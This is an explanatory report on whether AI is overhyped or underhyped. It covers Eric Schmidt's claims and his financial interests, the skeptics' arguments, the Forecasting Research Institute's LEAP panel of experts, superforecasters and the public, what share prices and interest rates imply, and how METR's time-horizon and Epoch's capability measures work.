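# Whether AI is underhyped or overhyped: forecasts for the next five to ten years and how to test them

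## What does it mean to call AI underhyped or overhyped?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people normally do with their minds, such as writing, translating, programming and proving theorems. Companies have spent heavily on such systems since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Over the same period, some well-placed people have argued that the world still expects too little of AI, while others have argued that its makers have oversold it. The two sides often fail to address each other's claims, because they measure AI against different people's expectations, over different periods, and sometimes with different technologies in mind.

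The best-known claim that AI is underrated comes from Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. On April 9, 2025, he told the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he believed "the AI revolution is underhyped" (*Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). Two days later he made the same case in an interview at the TED conference, released as *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025).

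### Schmidt's reasons, interests and record

Schmidt's main reason for calling AI underhyped is that most people have the wrong product in mind. In Coconote's transcript of the TED interview, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he tells the audience that they think of AI as ChatGPT, which writes brilliantly but makes mistakes. ChatGPT runs on an AI model, a program that gets its behavior from training. During training, an algorithm extracts patterns from many examples and stores them as numbers called parameters, which the model then uses to respond to new inputs. Schmidt argued that by 2025 newer models could plan as well as write fluently, trying one route to an answer, then backing up and trying another. Planning makes agents possible. An agent is a model with tools and a memory that can carry a task through many steps without a person directing each one. Schmidt expects companies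 to chain agents together until computers run all business processes.

He also expects more computing power to keep producing new abilities. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. A language model needs roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At a Harvard forum in December 2025, Schmidt said that more data, electricity and chips bring out one new behavior after another (*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*, The Harvard Crimson, 2025). Planning also increases the computation needed each time a model runs; at TED he cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 times more. This is why so much of his testimony to Congress was about power stations. He thought the most likely estimate was that data centers would need another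 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. An average American nuclear plant supplies about one gigawatt.

He told Congress that AI programmers would replace traditional ones, and that within a year the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students. He said that "some people think" human-level intelligence is three to four years away, and that the industry believes superintelligence, meaning intelligence above the human level, could come within a decade. At Harvard he predicted self-improving AI in four years. At TED he mentioned a study that, under many assumptions, projects productivity growth of 30% a year. That rate would double output per worker in about 2.6 years and multiply it almost fourteenfold in ten. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated a productivity gain of less than 1% over a decade.

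Schmidt attributes many of these numbers to others, with phrases like "some people think", "we believe, as an industry" and "there's a study", so it is unclear what he himself expects. His firmest forecast is the one about mathematicians, and it has held up well. By August 2026, even a skeptical column in Business Standard acknowledged that AI had begun to solve problems that had puzzled the greatest mathematicians for years.

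Schmidt also stands to gain if people believe him. *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business* (Blum, 2026) reports that he co-founded and chairs Bolt Data & Energy, which has raised $150 million and wants to build up to 10 gigawatts of power for AI data centers in West Texas. While asking Congress for more energy of every kind, he said he was investing in fusion. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, lists him among the investors in its $124 million Series A funding round. When he dismissed talk of an AI bubble in October 2026, his evidence was Anthropic's growing revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI could leave companies needing fewer workers*. These interests don't make him wrong, but they are a good reason to ask for a version of his claim that could turn out false.

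Eric Schmidt has tended to expect too little of AI. In March 2016, a week after a Google program beat the world's top Go player, he argued that automation would affect only very low-skill, repetitive work, as Fortune (2016) reported. By October 2026 he thought a company of 10,000 could do without "a couple of thousand people", many of them in coordination jobs. In February 2017 he told a security conference that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI. He had thought that machine learning would neither scale up nor generalize beyond narrow tasks, until a 2012 experiment in which a Google network learned to recognize cats in YouTube images changed his mind. *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt* (Hackett, 2017) reports that in the same appearance he still put general AI decades away. Eight years later he was passing on estimates that it would take three to four years.

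That history may count in Schmidt's favor, since he has seen from the inside how easy it is to underrate the technology. But people who have been wrong in one direction sometimes overcorrect, and a handful of remarks is little evidence either way. Some of the remarks can't be graded. In 2017 he staked his reputation on the prediction that the story of the next five years would be AI reducing traffic accidents, improving medical diagnoses and the like, but he did not say by how much.

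### The case that AI is oversold

David Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, counts himself among the skeptics, but he does not think AI is fake. *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (Karpf, 2026) calls "the A.I. future" vaporware, meaning a product that a company announces and never delivers. Karpf accepts that programmers find AI coding tools very useful, and calls this an "interesting, but bounded" development. Programming has changed before, he notes, and is changing again. He objects to the step from there to a transformed society. In an interview, *Back to the Futurity* (Riley, 2026), he discusses how technology companies use such visions of the future to gain power in the present.

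Karpf adds that a person's verdict depends on their vantage point and on what they count as AI. He cites a *New York Times* writer who tried to live without AI for 48 hours and found it nearly impossible, because he counted the software behind power grids, supply chains and spam filters. Karpf thinks the two days would have been trivially easy had the writer given up only generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether AI is indispensable, because they define it differently.

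Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it for a 1955 grant proposal. In her account, it was a marketing term meant to hold together a mixed bag of research problems and appeal to a funder. Today it covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech, match faces and generate text. She writes that lumping them together creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. She also recalls that the field has overpromised before. Disappointing official reviews in the United States in 1966 and in Britain in 1973 led to deep funding cuts, the first of the "AI winters".

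If Bender is right, asking whether AI is underhyped makes sense only once we name the systems we mean, and that requirement seems fair. Her further claim, that these are all separate systems built for separate purposes, fits a protein program and a Go program better than it fits the large language models of 2026, because a single model can translate a letter, write software and work on a mathematics problem. The AI winters show that researchers have badly misjudged their own field, which is a reason for caution about today's promises, but we can't tell from them how large the present error is.

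Other critics mean only that investors have paid too much. The writer Ed Zitron was among the first to call AI a bubble, and *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025) debates the finances of the boom. These critics could be right even if AI turns out to be very powerful, because competition might push prices so low that customers keep most of the benefit and shareholders lose their money. According to Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow wants the bubble to burst so that people can salvage what is useful, which assumes that some of the technology is worth keeping.

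### Too much now, too little later

Many people in the industry consider AI both overhyped and underhyped, depending on the period. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said in interviews that AI is overhyped in the near term and underappreciated in the longer term. According to Understanding AI, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks the need to raise money has pushed AI leaders into unrealistic promises about the pace of progress, but he is "very bullish on technology" overall.

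The tendency to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run is known among technologists as Amara's law, after Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future. Its origin is uncertain. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates Amara's wording to 1978 but also quotes J.C.R. Licklider's 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*, which calls it "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what one year can bring and underestimate what five or ten can. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* reports that Amara said it to colleagues in the 1960s, but describes the origin as unclear. Bill Gates's version, which compares two years with ten, dates from 1996, according to WIST (2023). By these dates, Licklider's version is the earliest in print, and he was evidently repeating something he had heard.

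Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives two sensible reasons why the pattern might hold. Enthusiasts lose sight of the mundane obstacles that limit a new technology's immediate effect, and people fail to see how its consequences compound over a long period. Still, the saying's popularity is weak evidence about AI, because people quote it about technologies that eventually succeeded and rarely about those that never did. Without dates, it is also hard to disprove, because any disappointment can count as the short run. Gates's numbers turn it into a testable prediction that the expectations a group holds in 2026 should prove too high for 2028 and too low for 2036.

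### Four things to settle first

Someone who calls AI underhyped is comparing expectations with results. The claim is true or false only once the speaker specifies whose expectations they mean, what quantity those expectations concern, by what date, and with what probability.

The people in this dispute are talking about different groups' expectations. Schmidt was referring to a TED audience that thinks of AI as chatbots, Zitron to investors, and Karpf to the visions that technology companies put out. Surveys of the public, AI experts and practiced forecasters give quite different figures, so AI can beat one group's expectations while falling short of another's.

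AI can be unpopular without being underrated, but people often confuse disliking AI with expecting little from it. Only 16% of Americans expect AI to be positive for society, according to a Pew Research poll that Salon cites, against 40% who expect it to be negative. Those figures don't measure how large an effect people expect, and someone who fears mass unemployment from AI may rate its power higher than Schmidt does. Schmidt complained in November 2026 that the industry does "a terrible job of marketing our benefits". TechRadar's *Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits* replied that people may understand AI well and dislike what it does to their electricity bills.

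Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most mental work. Definitions vary, so two people who give different years for AGI may mean different things by the term.

Giving a prediction a date makes it possible to show that it was wrong. Forecasters are rarely certain, so a forecast also needs a probability, such as a 30% chance that an event happens by the end of 2031. For a quantity, a forecaster can give a range and a median, the value that the result is equally likely to fall above or below. A group's median forecast is usually the middle one when its members' forecasts are ranked. If an event given a 30% chance happens, that does not refute the forecast. But over many forecasts, one can check whether the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the events they gave a 30% chance happened.

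Let *m* be a group's median forecast of a quantity for a given date, and *q* the quantity's actual value on that date. AI was underhyped relative to that group on that measure if *q* is greater than *m*, and overhyped if *q* is smaller. The comparison reverses when the forecast is of the year in which something first happens, because an early arrival means that the group expected too little. Comparing the miss with the group's range shows how bad it was.

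### Capability and impact

It is also easy to confuse AI's capability with its impact. Capability is what an AI system can do when people test it or use it. Researchers often measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score different systems. Impact is what changes in the economy and society because people use AI. Capability can grow much faster than impact, because impact also depends on price, trust, regulation, habit and the time it takes to reorganize work.

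The Business Standard column from August 2026 acknowledges AI's progress in mathematics, coding and agents, but cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of workers in which 14% used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. The columnist concludes that AI "is over-promising and has under-arrived", though its promoters may yet be right in the long run. This conclusion is compatible with Schmidt's complaint about people who think only of ChatGPT, because it concerns use and impact, while his complaint is mostly about capability.

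Suppose a 2026 survey asks the public and the leaders of AI companies to make two forecasts, each with a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the result.

| | Capability: longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time at the end of 2031 | Impact: average yearly growth in US output per hour worked, 2027 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Public: median (90% range) | 1 week (1 day to 2 months) | 1.5% (0% to 3.5%) |
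| Company leaders: median (90% range) | 1 month (1 week to 1 year) | 6% (3.5% to 12%) |
| Result | 3 months | 3% |

Productivity growth of 3% is twice the public's median forecast and half the leaders', so the public underhyped AI and the leaders overhyped it. The leaders' error was more serious, because they thought growth that low was very unlikely, while the public's range included it. The leaders did better on capability. Both groups expected too little, but only the leaders' range included the result. The leaders therefore underestimated what AI could do and overestimated its effect on the economy, so a newspaper could truthfully report either that they underhyped AI or that they overhyped it.

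(Productivity growth has causes besides AI, so a serious version of the second question would need a way to separate them.)

Schmidt could state his claim as a 75% chance that US output per hour will grow faster from 2027 to 2031 than the median American expected in 2026. Karpf might answer with a 90% chance that it will grow more slowly than the leaders of AI companies expected. Both forecasts, including the percentages, are made up. Growth of 3% would bear out both, and a scoring rule, a formula for grading probability forecasts, could then reward each man for how confident he had been.

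## What do experts, forecasters, the public and investors expect of AI by 2030 and 2040?

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has put the same questions about AI, each tied to a specific date, to AI experts, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and ordinary Americans. This makes the survey a good way to check claims that one group or another expects too little of AI. Investors don't take part as a group, but the prices they trade at depend on their expectations, so economists can try to infer those expectations from prices.

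### Who answers LEAP's questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twelve of the experts had appeared on TIME's lists of the most influential people in AI. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom scored in the top 2% in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament on world politics.

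The institute sends out five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. For most quantities, it asks each person for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. Someone whose 25th percentile is 9% thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the result will be 9% or lower. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and everyone can win prizes for accuracy, which gives them a reason to report what they really think. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

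LEAP's sample of the public differs somewhat from the American public. The institute recruited mostly people who had stayed with its earlier, demanding studies, then added Republicans over 50 and people with no education beyond high school. It weights the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. Weighting can't correct for people's willingness to take long surveys about the future, so the respondents have probably thought about AI more than other Americans have.

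The experts also selected themselves. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists, 280 had completed a survey. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results barely changed.

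### The forecasts of 2025, and what laboratory leaders said

In the first three waves, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. The panelists had seen an earlier estimate of 2%, so they thought they were predicting a ninefold rise. The best estimate for November 2024 is 4.1%, which makes the predicted rise closer to fourfold. They expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1% in 2024. They also expected 15% of adults to use AI every day for companionship or emotional support by 2030, and 30% by 2040, up from 6%.

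These are large changes, and the public mostly expected smaller ones. Its median forecast for work hours was 10%. Superforecasters usually agreed with the experts or gave slightly lower forecasts. Their forecast was much lower for driverless cars, which they expected to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with the public's 12% and the experts' 20%. But they expected drugs discovered with AI to earn 45% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%.

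The heads of the AI laboratories expected far more than any of these groups. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk saw a chance of about 100% that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and in August 2025 expected AGI in five to ten years, "possibly the lower end of that".

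Murphy and colleagues admit that they can't compare such statements directly with LEAP's questions. The closest question describes three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. In the "slow" one, AI remains a capable assistant. The average expert expected that in 2030, 23% of the panel would pick "rapid" as the best description and 28% would pick "slow". Critics have disputed how to read those answers.

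Forecasts differ more clearly on jobs. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected employment in six white-collar occupations, including law and software development, to grow by 2% from the start of 2025 to the end of 2030. Growth would have been 6.8% if the recent trend had continued, so the median expert expected a slowdown, though not necessarily because of AI.

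The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, six of which were still unsolved when the panel answered. For 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less and another quarter at 81% or more.

### The Technological Richter Scale

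LEAP's broadest question uses the Technological Richter Scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. The scale ranks inventions by their effect on society. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so the effect at each level is a multiple of the effect at the level below. The VCR is at Level 6, a "technology of the year". Credit cards and social media are at Level 7 (technologies of the decade), electricity and the automobile at Level 8 (the century), and agriculture and the Industrial Revolution at Level 9 (the millennium). Level 10 is for events that change the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans.

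Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels that AI's net impact might reach by the end of 2040. The panelist's expected level is the average of those levels, weighted by their probabilities. For example, someone who gives Levels 7 and 9 a 50% chance each has an expected level of 8.

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked the question in the summer of 2025 and repeated it in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the mean for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' mean rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought it close to the experts'. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and the experts widened.

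If each level on Silver's scale meant ten times the impact of the last, a rise of 0.20 would multiply the expected impact by about 1.6, and the superforecasters' rise would multiply it by about 2.5. These multiples are only a rough guide, because the scale has no exact base. Most of the experts and superforecasters who answered twice stayed within one level of their first forecast, but 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

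By spring 2026 the average expert gave Level 8 a 35% chance, Level 9 a 24% chance and Level 10 an 11% chance. The average expert therefore saw about one chance in three (Levels 9 and 10 combined) that AI will matter at least as much as the Industrial Revolution by 2040, and a 30% chance that it will matter no more than credit cards did.

The institute will never score this question, since it considers the answer too subjective. "Net impact" is also vague, because a technology that did enormous good and enormous harm might rank high or low. The scale is useful for tracking how a group's expectations change, but nobody can use it to show that the group was wrong.

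### When the panel expects AGI

In the same wave, respondents forecast the year in which more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, under a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

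The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

It is easy to misread those dates as the years by which the panel thinks AGI more likely than not. An 80% chance that AGI arrives at all, times a 50% chance that it then comes by 2050, gives only about 40%. On these numbers, an expert would reach even odds some time in the later 2050s. (This is approximate, because one person's median need not go with another's.)

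The word "every" in the definition also pushes the date back, since a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI by years. The panel expected fast progress on a narrower test. The evaluator METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. The median expert gave even odds that some model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. For the end of 2026, experts predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

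### Harm, growth and happiness

LEAP's next two waves, from May to July 2026, covered AI's possible effects on people's lives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70%, and the public at only 35%. Yet in the spring wave, 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public therefore views AI less favorably than experts do, even though it expects less of AI and thinks a disaster is less likely.

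Many of the newer forecasts depend on how fast AI improves by 2030. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 10% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, compared with 2% if progress is slow.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* applies the same method to benefits. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, ten years more than with slow progress. In the same rapid scenario, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently. That would be extraordinary by historical standards but far below the 30% a year that Schmidt mentioned at TED, even though these experts were told to assume AI that can surpass the best human workers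 by 2030. They gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Average life satisfaction worldwide is now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and no group's median forecast rose above 6.1 in any scenario.

### Disagreement inside the groups

The group medians don't show how widely experts disagreed. On work hours in 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a median forecast of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. Individual experts were about as uncertain about their own answers, with the median expert giving a 25th percentile of 9% and a 75th percentile of 28%. For the share of new drug sales in 2040 that will come from AI-discovered drugs, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more.

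Murphy and colleagues separate these two kinds of spread. They combine all the experts' probability distributions into one and split its variance:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts

Across the questions that allowed this split, the first part made up 49% of the total and the second 51%. Even if the experts settled all their differences, about half of the uncertainty would remain.

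Experts tend to expect more AI progress than the public does, but the gap is smaller than the medians suggest. Out of 68 forecasts, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% and more on 21%, with no clear difference on the rest. But if we pick one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert will expect more progress only about 58% of the time, leaving ties aside. Among the experts, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same range of answers, contrary to the common idea that economists are the skeptics and industry insiders the enthusiasts.

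Superforecasters and the public are divided too. In spring 2026, 43% of superforecasters considered Level 8 on the Richter scale most likely. Among the public, 37% thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions and 39% thought it would make them worse. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a separate 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. The survey found wide disagreement within every group about how likely rapid progress is.

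### What share prices can tell us

Investors have money at stake, which is a reason to take their expectations seriously, but those expectations have to be inferred from prices. In theory, the price of a share equals the value today of all future payouts to its owner. If payouts grow at a constant rate *g* and investors require a yearly return *r*, the price is next year's payout divided by *r* − *g*. With a required return of 8%, a price of 25 times next year's payout implies that payouts will grow 4% a year forever, and a price of 50 times implies 6%.

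Different beliefs about AI can produce the same share price. A company could be worth $1 trillion because investors are confident that it will be a solid business, or because they see a 10% chance that it will be worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing. Share prices also depend on expected profits, which can be high even if investors don't expect AI to transform society, or low even if they do.

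LEAP's experts did not think the market was badly mispricing AI companies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey wave from late 2025, the median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. That is about 7% a year, an unremarkable rate for shares in general. Value per employee is an imperfect measure, since a company can also raise it by cutting staff. The experts also saw a one-in-four chance that the figure would fall to $13 million or less in 2026.

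### The interest-rate argument

Interest rates may reveal more about growth in the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this case in an online post and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so real rates should be high whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe.

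In the simplest textbook model, the real rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

where *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% gives 31%.

When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They saw two possible explanations. Either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years and AI's enthusiasts expect too much, or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. The rates don't show which explanation is right.

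Low long-term interest rates may not rule out a substantial chance of transformative AI. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that explosive growth or extinction will come well before 2056. If either happened, a bond that pays out in 2056 would be almost worthless to them, because they would be dead or too rich to need the money. They should therefore pay about 20% less for the bond. Over 30 years, that discount adds only −ln(0.8)/30, or about 0.7 percentage points, to its yearly return. The effects of government borrowing and central bank policy could easily hide a change that small. Even a 50% chance would add only 2.3 points. In this simple model, low long-term rates are good evidence that investors are not *confident* of explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss it.

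Later work disagrees about how expectations of transformative AI would affect interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on what form economic growth takes: people who expect AI to bring new treatments that add decades to life might save more to afford them, which would push rates down. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds a reason for rates to rise even further. In this model, AI takes over human work, and each household's share of the automated labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households compete to build wealth before then, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. The model uses current forecasts of when AI will arrive, so if investors believed those forecasts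 and accepted the model's assumptions, the rise in rates would be easy to see.

Markets might also be slow to correct themselves for a practical reason. An investor who is sure that rates will rise can bet against long-term bonds, but might wait many years for the payoff, and would have no use for it if rates rose because extinction was near.

### The groups side by side

The LEAP figures below are medians, except for the Richter levels, which are means for 2040. The AGI years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

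| Group | Capability | Use and effects | Disagreement inside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030; AGI in 2050 | AI assists with 18% of US work hours in 2030; Richter level 8.06 | On work hours, a quarter said 9% or less and a quarter 30% or more |
| Superforecasters | Eight-hour tasks by 2028; AGI in 2047 | Driverless cars provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030; Richter level 7.89 | 43% thought Richter Level 8 most likely, and the rest chose another level |
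| US public | Eight-hour tasks by 2037 | AI assists with 10% of US work hours in 2030; Richter level 7.25 | 37% expect AI to improve people's difficult decisions, 39% to worsen them |
| Laboratory leaders | AI better than almost all people by 2026 or 2027 (Amodei); AGI between 2030 and 2035 (Hassabis) | Unemployment could reach 10% to 20% by 2030 (Amodei) | Several years between the earliest and latest dates |
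| Investors | Not confident of transformative AI within 30 years, judging by interest rates in the early 2020s | Leading AI companies worth $14.2 million per employee in 2025 | Hidden, because a price combines many views |

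## How fast are AI's measured abilities growing, and do the measures reflect real work?

LEAP's panel could forecast AI's software ability in hours because METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures it that way. METR's chart shows AI's time horizon rising exponentially, by about the same factor in each equal period. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip, and that the chart helped start a campaign to slow AI down. Because the chart has been so influential, it is important to examine what METR asks AI to do and whom it times.

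### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks that a program can score, mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the AI sees four file names and picks the one most likely to contain a password. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a skilled person 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

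METR gets from these tasks to a time horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled people do each task against the clock. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, usually several times each, with no human help.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
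4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon.

In Nguyen and Fithian's notation, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people *t* minutes, *α* measures how strong the agent is, and *β* measures how fast its success falls with length. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of task length lowers it by *β*. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*. At 80% the odds are four to one, and the left side is about 1.39.

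An agent with *α* = 3.54 and *β* = 0.6 would have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. This fits the finding of Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The same agent would still complete about 14% of eight-hour tasks. If the curve held at a 99% success rate, its horizon there would be only about 18 seconds, so the measured horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate.

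METR measures a task's length by how long it takes humans, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes. The agent will also fail at many much shorter tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and little background to learn, whereas employees often rely on knowledge of a project built up over months.

### The doubling time

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released from 2019 to 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

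In January 2026 METR published a revision with 228 tasks, including 31 that are at least eight hours long, up from 14. It estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. At that rate the horizon grows about 6.9-fold in a year, compared with about 3.6-fold at the older seven-month rate.

Part of that difference comes from the period chosen and part from the tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper without any change in the models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Measured from 2019, the doubling time was still about 196 days.

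The human completion times are another weak point. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the results while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were more sensitive. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

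This makes sense, because an error that affects every task equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, while an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR's strongest testers tended to get the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

METR's next update came on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Some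 abilities continued to improve exponentially. (The summary gives the earlier doubling time as four months, which is close to 131 days.)

The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to something like choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI is a "normal technology", told MIT Technology Review that the weak results did not surprise him.

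Two tasks can't establish how good AI's judgment is in general. A score of zero also doesn't show how close the models are to designing a useful test. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a horizon measured on programming tasks applies to the rest of a researcher's job.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons cover a narrow range of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is broader. It merges dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model, using the formula

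score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 1, a model one unit stronger scores 73%, and a model two units stronger scores 88%.

Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that fit all of them best, much as a chess federation works out players' ratings from their games. Two models can get comparable numbers even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. Very old and very new models often need such links, because the old ones score near zero on current benchmarks and the new ones score near 100% on older benchmarks.

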